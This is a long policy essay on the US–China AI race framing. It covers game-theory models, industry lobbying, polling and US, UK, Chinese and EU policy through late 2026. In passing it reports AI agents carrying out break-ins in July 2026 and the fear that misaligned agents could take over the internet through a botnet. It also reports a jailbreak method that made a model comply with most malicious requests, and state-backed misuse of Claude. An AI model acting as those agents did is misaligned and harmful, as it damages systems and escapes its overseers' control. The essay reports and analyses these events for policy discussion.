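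The first two premises became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people in policy circles came to believe that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning lasting dominance. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" expresses much the same idea.

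Abiri adds a condition that such slogans leave out, which is that the security a country gains by being first must exceed the danger it creates by releasing powerful systems quickly and with few safeguards. A simple game shows how important this condition is.

### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The table shows the scores under two beliefs about racing.

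| What the countries do | If racing is safe for the racer | If racing endangers the racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races and the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

If racing is safe, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. When China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. When China races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

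Under the second belief, the 3 and the 4 switch places, because a country that races alone now risks an accident with its own AI. The United States then does better by slowing down if China slows down (4 instead of 3), but still does better by racing if China races (2 instead of 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Once both countries are slowing down, or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone.

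Which of those two outcomes occurs depends on trust. If Washington puts the chance that China will slow down at *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore better if *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better by one point at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust would make slowing down the better choice.

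People therefore infer the payoffs from how AI is framed. Someone who hears only about national power will probably picture the prisoner's dilemma, while someone who hears that AI could escape everyone's control will probably picture the stag hunt. Amodei has made public statements that fit each game. Abiri quotes his July 2023 testimony to Congress that a pause in American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. His 2026 proposal for coordinated pacing makes more sense if the race is a stag hunt, where racing also endangers the country in front.

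Either belief about the danger could be wrong, so the payoffs depend on more than rhetoric. The break-ins of July 2026 are some evidence for the second, since a leading American developer's own agents caused the harm, not a rival's.

Unlike the players in this game, real governments choose repeatedly, and fear of later retaliation can keep two countries cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma. But a government has less reason to fear retaliation if it believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage that puts it beyond reach. The game also leaves out the possibility that the two governments disagree about whether racing is safe. If Beijing thinks it is safe, it will race, and Washington's best reply is to race as well, even if Washington thinks racing is dangerous.

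### What companies asked for

Companies used the race argument when they replied to the White House's February 2025 request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable AI models.

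Lehane applied the same reasoning to copyright. He argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American developers could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, "the race for AI is effectively over." The submission also proposed a national security waiver from environmental review for AI infrastructure. In a further submission that October, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51.

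Google's submission (2025) also described a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic (2025) used similar language about American dominance but wanted the government to keep the federal AI Safety Institute and test powerful models, whether foreign or domestic. It thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them.

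The three companies disagreed most clearly about a January 2025 rule that restricted worldwide exports of advanced chips. The table shows how each company used competition with China in its argument.

| Company | Argued against | Argued for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State laws on frontier models; limits on training with copyrighted work | Strict controls on chips for China, with easier access for more friendly countries |
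| Google | State laws on frontier models; the burden of the export rule on American cloud companies | "Balanced" export controls and more resources for enforcement |
| Anthropic | Slow permits for power plants and data centers | Tighter chip controls, government testing and possibly mandatory tests |

Each company's proposal for beating China suited its business. Google sells cloud computing abroad, copyright holders were suing OpenAI, and Anthropic sells no chips. Such a policy can still help the country, but the company's interest in it is a reason to check its premises independently.

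These documents only partly support Abiri, who cites them as evidence that the industry uses national security to resist regulation. That is a fair description of OpenAI's and Google's requests about state laws, but it is less fair to Anthropic. Abiri quotes the company's call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment," but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies." The passage concerns how quickly the government buys and uses AI, not the rules that developers must follow.

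### Strict rules in the name of the race

Export controls are strict regulation too, and American companies bear much of the burden. Abiri notes that restrictions on sales to China were expected to reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. The race is therefore used to argue for rules that slow China and against rules that slow American developers.

Anthropic has cited the race with China to argue for both trade rules and domestic ones. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked the government to maintain and strengthen the export rule that Google had criticized. Later, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development crucial to American leadership. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee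 that Congress should also consider stopping Chinese-owned companies from using the best American models. Anthropic had already stopped such companies from using its own models, giving up some sales.

Chhabra asked only for voluntary standards on testing models before release. The race argument seems to support export controls more easily than mandatory domestic rules, because an export control visibly holds China back while a safety test visibly delays an American company. Domestic rules can still fit the argument if their supporters present them as a source of strength, as some Democrats in Congress have done. A rule against biased hiring software is harder to present this way, so its supporters usually have to argue that some things matter more than speed. Khlaaf and West complain that the race has lowered safety standards for military AI, even where failures could kill people.

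### How large the American lead is

Abiri's main evidence that leads don't last comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are old for AI, and the MMLU scores may exaggerate the convergence, because the test can't show which model is better when both answer nearly every question correctly.

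A newer estimate, from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, though the company calls such estimates uncertain. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind while China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces.

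The lead in chips is much larger. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Both sides can explain why such a large lead in chips has produced such a small lead in models. Abiri thinks know-how spreads quickly through published models, researchers who change jobs and cheaper training methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after spending about $6 million on training, although the full development cost was probably much higher. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies keep up largely by smuggling chips, renting American chips in data centers abroad and training their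 models on millions of answers collected from American ones, which is a form of distillation.

Stricter government controls that close these routes should widen the gap if Anthropic is right, but leave it at a few months if Abiri is. Anthropic estimates that such policies could produce a gap of 12 to 24 months, and it has a direct interest in them because they would hold back competitors that copy its models.

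### What a lead would be worth

Critics of the race argument also ask what a lead consists of and how a country could turn it into power. In Anthropic's best example, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. The company gave its model Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security flaws in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

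Anthropic also worries that AI could make repression easier. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish others, and those people could refuse. AI could do much of this work instead. This is a serious reason to care which governments have powerful AI, but an American lead would not by itself stop China from using weaker systems on its own citizens. Anthropic points out that China already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang.

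Even defenders of the race argument doubt that better models are enough. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Chhabra told the senators that China's manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that China has over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity. In Chhabra's view, this could leave China far better placed to exploit powerful AI. A country can therefore lead on model tests and still gain less military power from AI than its rival.

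China can also benefit from America's lead in AI. Chhabra described an espionage campaign in September 2025 in which attackers backed by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organizations and used Anthropic's Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. America's lead in models gave the attackers a better tool and did not protect the targets. This case supports stronger safeguards and tighter access to American models more than it supports building the next model faster.

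In Anthropic's better scenario, China would still match America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. That lead would give the United States time to repair software, write international rules or test new systems more carefully. Anthropic argues that a close race makes all of this harder, because companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments are reluctant to regulate.

The stag hunt shows when that argument works. A country with a large lead could slow down while its rival races and still stay ahead. Its score for slowing down alone might then rise from 1 to 2.5, which beats the 2 it would get from racing, so slowing down would become its best choice whatever the rival did. But the lead makes the country safer only if its government is willing to use some of it up. If officials treat every delay as a defeat, a longer lead leaves no more room for safety.

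### Whether rules cause delay

Abiri argues that good rules need not slow companies down, and takes most of the evidence from other industries. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years, while approvals rose. In Britain, a program that let financial firms test products under supervision cut their authorization time by 40 percent. These examples show that governments can speed up reviews, but not that companies would move as fast with a review as without one.

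The evidence on AI itself is weaker. One survey that Abiri presents as early data on AI rules asked investors about "digital assets," a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

The clearest AI example comes from China, where the technology company Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot, while regulators assessed its security. Abiri uses the case as evidence that China has real rules, but it is also evidence that rules can cause delay. Once regulators had standardized the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks.

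How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A rule that held back each release by one month would use up a third of a three-month lead, but only 4 to 8 percent of a 12-to-24-month lead. It also matters whether delays add up. If engineers can work on the next model while regulators examine the current one, the country stays one month behind where it would have been. If each review stops all work, the country is six months behind after six releases.

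### Whether China would slow down

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though people who say it won't restrain its AI companies often imply that it has none. The rules require security assessments and respect for "core socialist values," and companies had registered 346 services under them by March 2025. But the government dropped a broader licensing requirement from the draft, apparently to help the industry grow. China accepts some delay to maintain political control, which is weak evidence that it would accept delay to prevent the disasters that Americans warn about.

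Chinese companies' safety record gives more reason for doubt. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. This is limited evidence because Beijing makes policy largely in secret. The paper's notes also cite a news report that China is "starting to talk about AI superintelligence." There is some sign of public support for restraint. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that support for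 regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and people can want rules without wanting slower development.

Chinese officials use the race argument too. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" in AI. When officials on either side talk this way, they give the other side a reason to lower its estimate of *p*, the chance of restraint, which can help make the race argument's fourth premise true.

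Contacts between researchers could raise that estimate a little. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026, where American and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier models. But researchers cannot commit their governments to anything, so reliable ways for each country to check what the other is building would probably raise the estimate more.

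### What voters make of the race

The most direct experiment on this kind of message appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly assigned them to read one of three short articles or none. The first article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

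Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The articles had little effect on their answers, except that the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect.

This is weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade. All participants, including those who read no article, had already heard that an arms race was beginning, so GovAI's experiment could not measure the effect of hearing this. Its questions were also about weapons and cooperation, not rules for companies. The Hawking article made a similar point to the Musk article but did not have the same effect, so the one clear result may depend on the speaker or on chance. Many people also saw no conflict between cooperation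 and more military investment. Of those who favored cooperation, 29 percent also favored more investment, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated overall (correlation −0.05).

Recent polls suggest that Americans want their country to lead in AI but don't accept that it must give up rules to do so. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Many did not know that their country was ahead. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced, and 12 percent thought the United States was. Many Americans are therefore already inclined to believe a speaker who warns that China is winning, regardless of the models' test scores.

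When pollsters ask people to choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China, people tend to choose the rules. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. They did so even though the question included the race argument's premise that rules slow a country down. TIME reported similar skepticism about unregulated racing in a 2024 poll.

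Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depends on whether other countries develop them first. A player in the stag hunt would behave the same way, racing only if the rival does.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll that also found more support for safeguards than for leading China in technology. A coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI paid for the poll, but its result agrees with those of the other polls. Jones sees a disconnect between voters and the people in power. If Jones is right, the race argument blocks rules mainly because it persuades officials and legislators, not because the public demands speed. Schiff's earlier study fits this view, since it found no clear link between what the public and Congress said about competition with other countries.

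## How the two framings have shaped law and policy since 2023

If the race argument persuades officials more than voters, its influence should show in what governments have done. Officials' speeches are often weaker evidence of this than the legal power they used, the people they consulted and the other pressures on them at the time. A president can choose a policy for one reason and defend it with another, so speeches alone can't establish the argument's influence.

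### An order, a summit and two institutes

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. He used most of it to direct federal agencies to address matters such as discrimination, jobs and privacy. Under its strictest requirement, developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no model was then known to have passed, and share the results of safety tests. For this part of the order, the closest to the existential-risk frame, Biden relied on a national-security law because he could not get a new law through Congress in time. That law was the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets a president direct industry for the national defense.

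The Biden administration consulted fairly widely, though it met with companies first. The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House in May 2023, and Harris met labor, civil rights and consumer groups in July. Later that month the administration announced that seven companies had promised to test their models and let outsiders look for flaws.

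The order had other sources besides the warnings of that spring. Much of it continued the work on discrimination in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

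Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after the order. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," but it created no legal duties. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's main union federation, complained in an open letter that the summit had pushed aside the people AI affected most. The summit supports the critics' complaint about who gets heard better than Biden's order does.

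Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week to test advanced models. The British one grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million in April 2023, a month before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Ministers wanted the taskforce to make AI safe and to make Britain competitive in it. The statement may have changed the taskforce's direction, but it cannot have prompted the taskforce's creation.

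### Dominance as the stated aim

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He then ordered agencies to plan how to sustain America's global dominance in AI, and the Action Plan followed six months later (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Officials gave both national-security and economic reasons for the policy.

Party politics explains the revocation at least as well. Trump canceled 78 of Biden's executive actions that day, most of them unrelated to AI. The 2024 Republican platform had also promised to repeal the AI order, partly on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." An incoming Republican president would probably have revoked it even without competition from China over AI.

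The administration invited public comments on the Action Plan and received more than 10,000. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reports that Anthropic was among the first companies to publish its advice. Anthropic's main requests, on model security, chips and energy, all appear in the plan in some form, but this doesn't prove influence, because officials may already have intended to do those things. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk, a clear case of officials taking present harms off an agenda. The race with China doesn't explain the removal, since the guide was voluntary and the references hardly slowed anyone down, and the administration was removing similar language throughout the government.

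The British and American AI safety institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias still appears in some descriptions of its work, so the change may have been more one of emphasis. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. British ministers may have renamed the institute as much to please Washington as to redefine the danger from AI.

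In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But the center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both countries, work on catastrophic misuse fared better under the new label than work on bias.

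That summer, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans had proposed and supporters defended as necessary to keep ahead of China. The July 1 vote was 99 to 1, and followed objections that the ban would void state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but said that the federal law he wanted should not override state child safety laws. The race argument was evidently weakest against harms whose victims voters could picture.

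### Security powers turned on one company

In 2026 the administration used security law against Anthropic, a company that had asked for strong action on national security. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defense work. Officials had previously reserved that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its model as essential.

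On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Although the dispute concerned the surveillance of citizens, it was between a department and its contractor, so legislators and the public had no formal part in it. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably illegal punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

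Hostility to Anthropic explains the episode at least as well as fear for military supplies. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Altman said it contained similar limits. If he was right, the limits alone can't have made a company a security risk. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the department objected to letting a supplier make the final decision on how soldiers use a tool, and that the two contracts may have differed on that point.

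That June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like being who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic accompanied its warnings of catastrophe with proposals for wage insurance and a larger social safety net to help people who lose income to AI.

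Later that month, Garekar reports, the government suspended two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. The officials had no AI safety law to use, so they turned to export controls. These laws govern what foreigners may receive and are not meant to determine whether a product is safe for the public at home.

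Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of how far such measures exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests. The suspension is weak evidence of such a gap, because a company can consistently want a law with published tests and a right of appeal while disliking a sudden order that has neither. The order also came from an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court, though the fear about safeguards may have been genuine.

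The same month, Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. He would not require tests of every developer, but his officials would stop a particular product when they thought it necessary for security. This combination fits the race argument against general rules, but it also fits a president who prefers to decide case by case. Either way, outsiders may have nothing to discuss until an order against one company is over, whereas they can debate the wording of a general rule before it takes effect.

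### From a resignation to an industry's request

The idea of a coordinated slowdown had circulated for three months before the events of September 2026. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, which suggested that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. Felstead (2026) warned on the legal site Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent such a slowdown. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." Altman, whose company had paused its own training, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

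Jacob Coxon turned a specialist discussion into front-page news. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who saw the hazards kept going because they feared a competitor would move faster. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

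His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." The technologist's warning led Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which was far stricter than anything the companies wanted.

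Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He gave two reasons for changing course: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

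His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify it.

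According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei promised to protect the American lead and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, fight smuggling, and close off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers abroad. He thus argued for slowing China down in America's interest in the same essay in which he asked American companies to slow down for humanity's sake.

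Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all indicated support within days. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for its own products, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone building AI, so a slowdown would threaten its sales, but that kind of financial interest doesn't explain why Microsoft, which had also invested enormous sums, took the other side.

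### The answers from Washington and Beijing

Trump treated the call for a slowdown as a question about China. Garekar recounts that Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," then called the executives' fears "a hoax" in a phone call that Huang took on stage at a conference. Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president." He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy."

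David Sacks had the opposite economic complaint, that the rules would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Strict rules are unlikely to both ruin those companies and entrench them. The two men opposed the proposal on conflicting grounds, which suggests that neither argument was the administration's sole reason.

凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Bloomberg, reports that Sacks did support transparency and audit standards as long as the auditors were truly independent of the companies. He still opposed antitrust relief, and officials dismissed the companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

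The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company for allegedly agreeing to slow development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based the complaint on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers who would get slower progress for their money. Antitrust law was thus part of the obstacle to coordination, and would have been even if nobody had mentioned China.

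China's commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as official American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to deprive it of chips, computing power and models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher, argued that an ordinary company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilization.

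Xiang's objection identifies a real difficulty. Amodei can answer that export controls would give the United States enough of a lead to proceed cautiously, but a Chinese official has little reason to welcome that. Still, the ministry's response doesn't prove that the security language ruined a possible agreement. Beijing had denounced American chip controls for years and might have distrusted any proposal from an American company.

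Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This was a narrow measure, agreed while both were talking about the race. Trump was reluctant, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," according to Rugaber and colleagues.

### The White House meeting of September 29

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch on September 29. According to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*, Amodei had dined privately with him beforehand and declined to discuss the dinner. At the lunch, Huang sat at Trump's right and Musk at his left. The guests also included the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, OpenAI's president, Amazon's founder, Vance, the Treasury secretary and House Speaker Mike Johnson. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) adds the heads of the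 chip companies AMD and Broadcom and of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Neither account mentions anyone from a union, a civil rights group or a university.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review reports on these controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no means of enforcement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles.

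This is strong evidence that technologists had too much say in the decision, at least if the public should set the acceptable level of risk. But the executives who wrote the text had disagreed about the risk of extinction. Huang and Zuckerberg, who played down the danger, signed the same document as Amodei, who had warned of it. They all controlled companies the government wanted to influence, so officials would have needed their signatures on a voluntary agreement however AI was framed.

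The document contained no limit on the pace of development. It kept auditing, the one idea that Amodei and Sacks had both supported. Trump had told reporters that the contest with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place." After the meeting, Amodei spoke of working together to "win safely." A reader could take this as giving in to the race argument or as trying to keep the attention of a president who accepted no other argument. Amodei had already promised in his essay to protect the American lead, so the change was smaller than it might look.

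Trump had reasons besides China for favoring AI self-regulation. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Huang and Sacks as his advisers and says he wanted AI to fuel an economy that increasingly depended on it. His lunch with tech leaders also dealt with local opposition to data centers, which concerns a present harm, and Trump said the executives would give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he also rejected global regulation, which fits a general dislike of international rules.

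That day, Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. People who warn of extinction often use "superintelligence" to mean a system beyond human control, but the order made it the government's name for AI as a source of national pride.

### What followed by December

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used neither framing when it acted. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

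The FTC relied on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could give the September commitments some force after all, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception. But it doesn't let the FTC decide how fast the country should build more capable AI. Duball notes that Trump did not list the FTC among the agencies that would deal with misuse, so the investigation may not reflect a White House plan.

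In Congress, Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force. State legislatures kept passing laws, mostly on present concerns such as chatbots and automated decisions. By December 3, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

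The administration also issued a binding rule on chips. Since November 19, data centers that use advanced AI chips and supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a license, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such computing power.

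The rule closely matches one of the requests in Amodei's essay. The table compares the essay's main proposals with what had happened by early December.

| Proposal in the essay | What followed |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside each company | Anthropic's own commitment; a voluntary pledge by six companies to use auditors |
| Joint limits on pace, with antitrust protection | Refusal by the administration; a lawsuit by consumers |
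| Coordination with authoritarian governments | An American-Chinese channel for AI incidents |
| Tighter limits on China's access to chips | A binding rule on remote access |

Only the proposal that belonged to the national-security frame became binding law. This is suggestive, but the essay probably did not cause the rule, because the House had already passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and Anthropic and others had sought tighter controls since 2025.

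Chip policy had also recently loosened. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. Amodei told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. The national-security framing could justify either selling the chips or withholding them, so something else, such as revenue or Nvidia's influence, must help explain why Trump allowed the sales.

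### A European ban that rests on a present harm

Governments can act on AI without using either framing, as the EU did with a ban that began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban responds to an injury that people already suffer, and elected representatives and national governments approved the legislation.

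In January 2026, users of Musk's chatbot Grok caused an international scandal by making sexualized images of women and children from their photographs. The amendment containing the ban became law quickly, on July 27. The scandal, a clear definition and a product that few people would defend in public made the ban easier to pass than a limit on frontier models would be. Present harms in general do not share these advantages.

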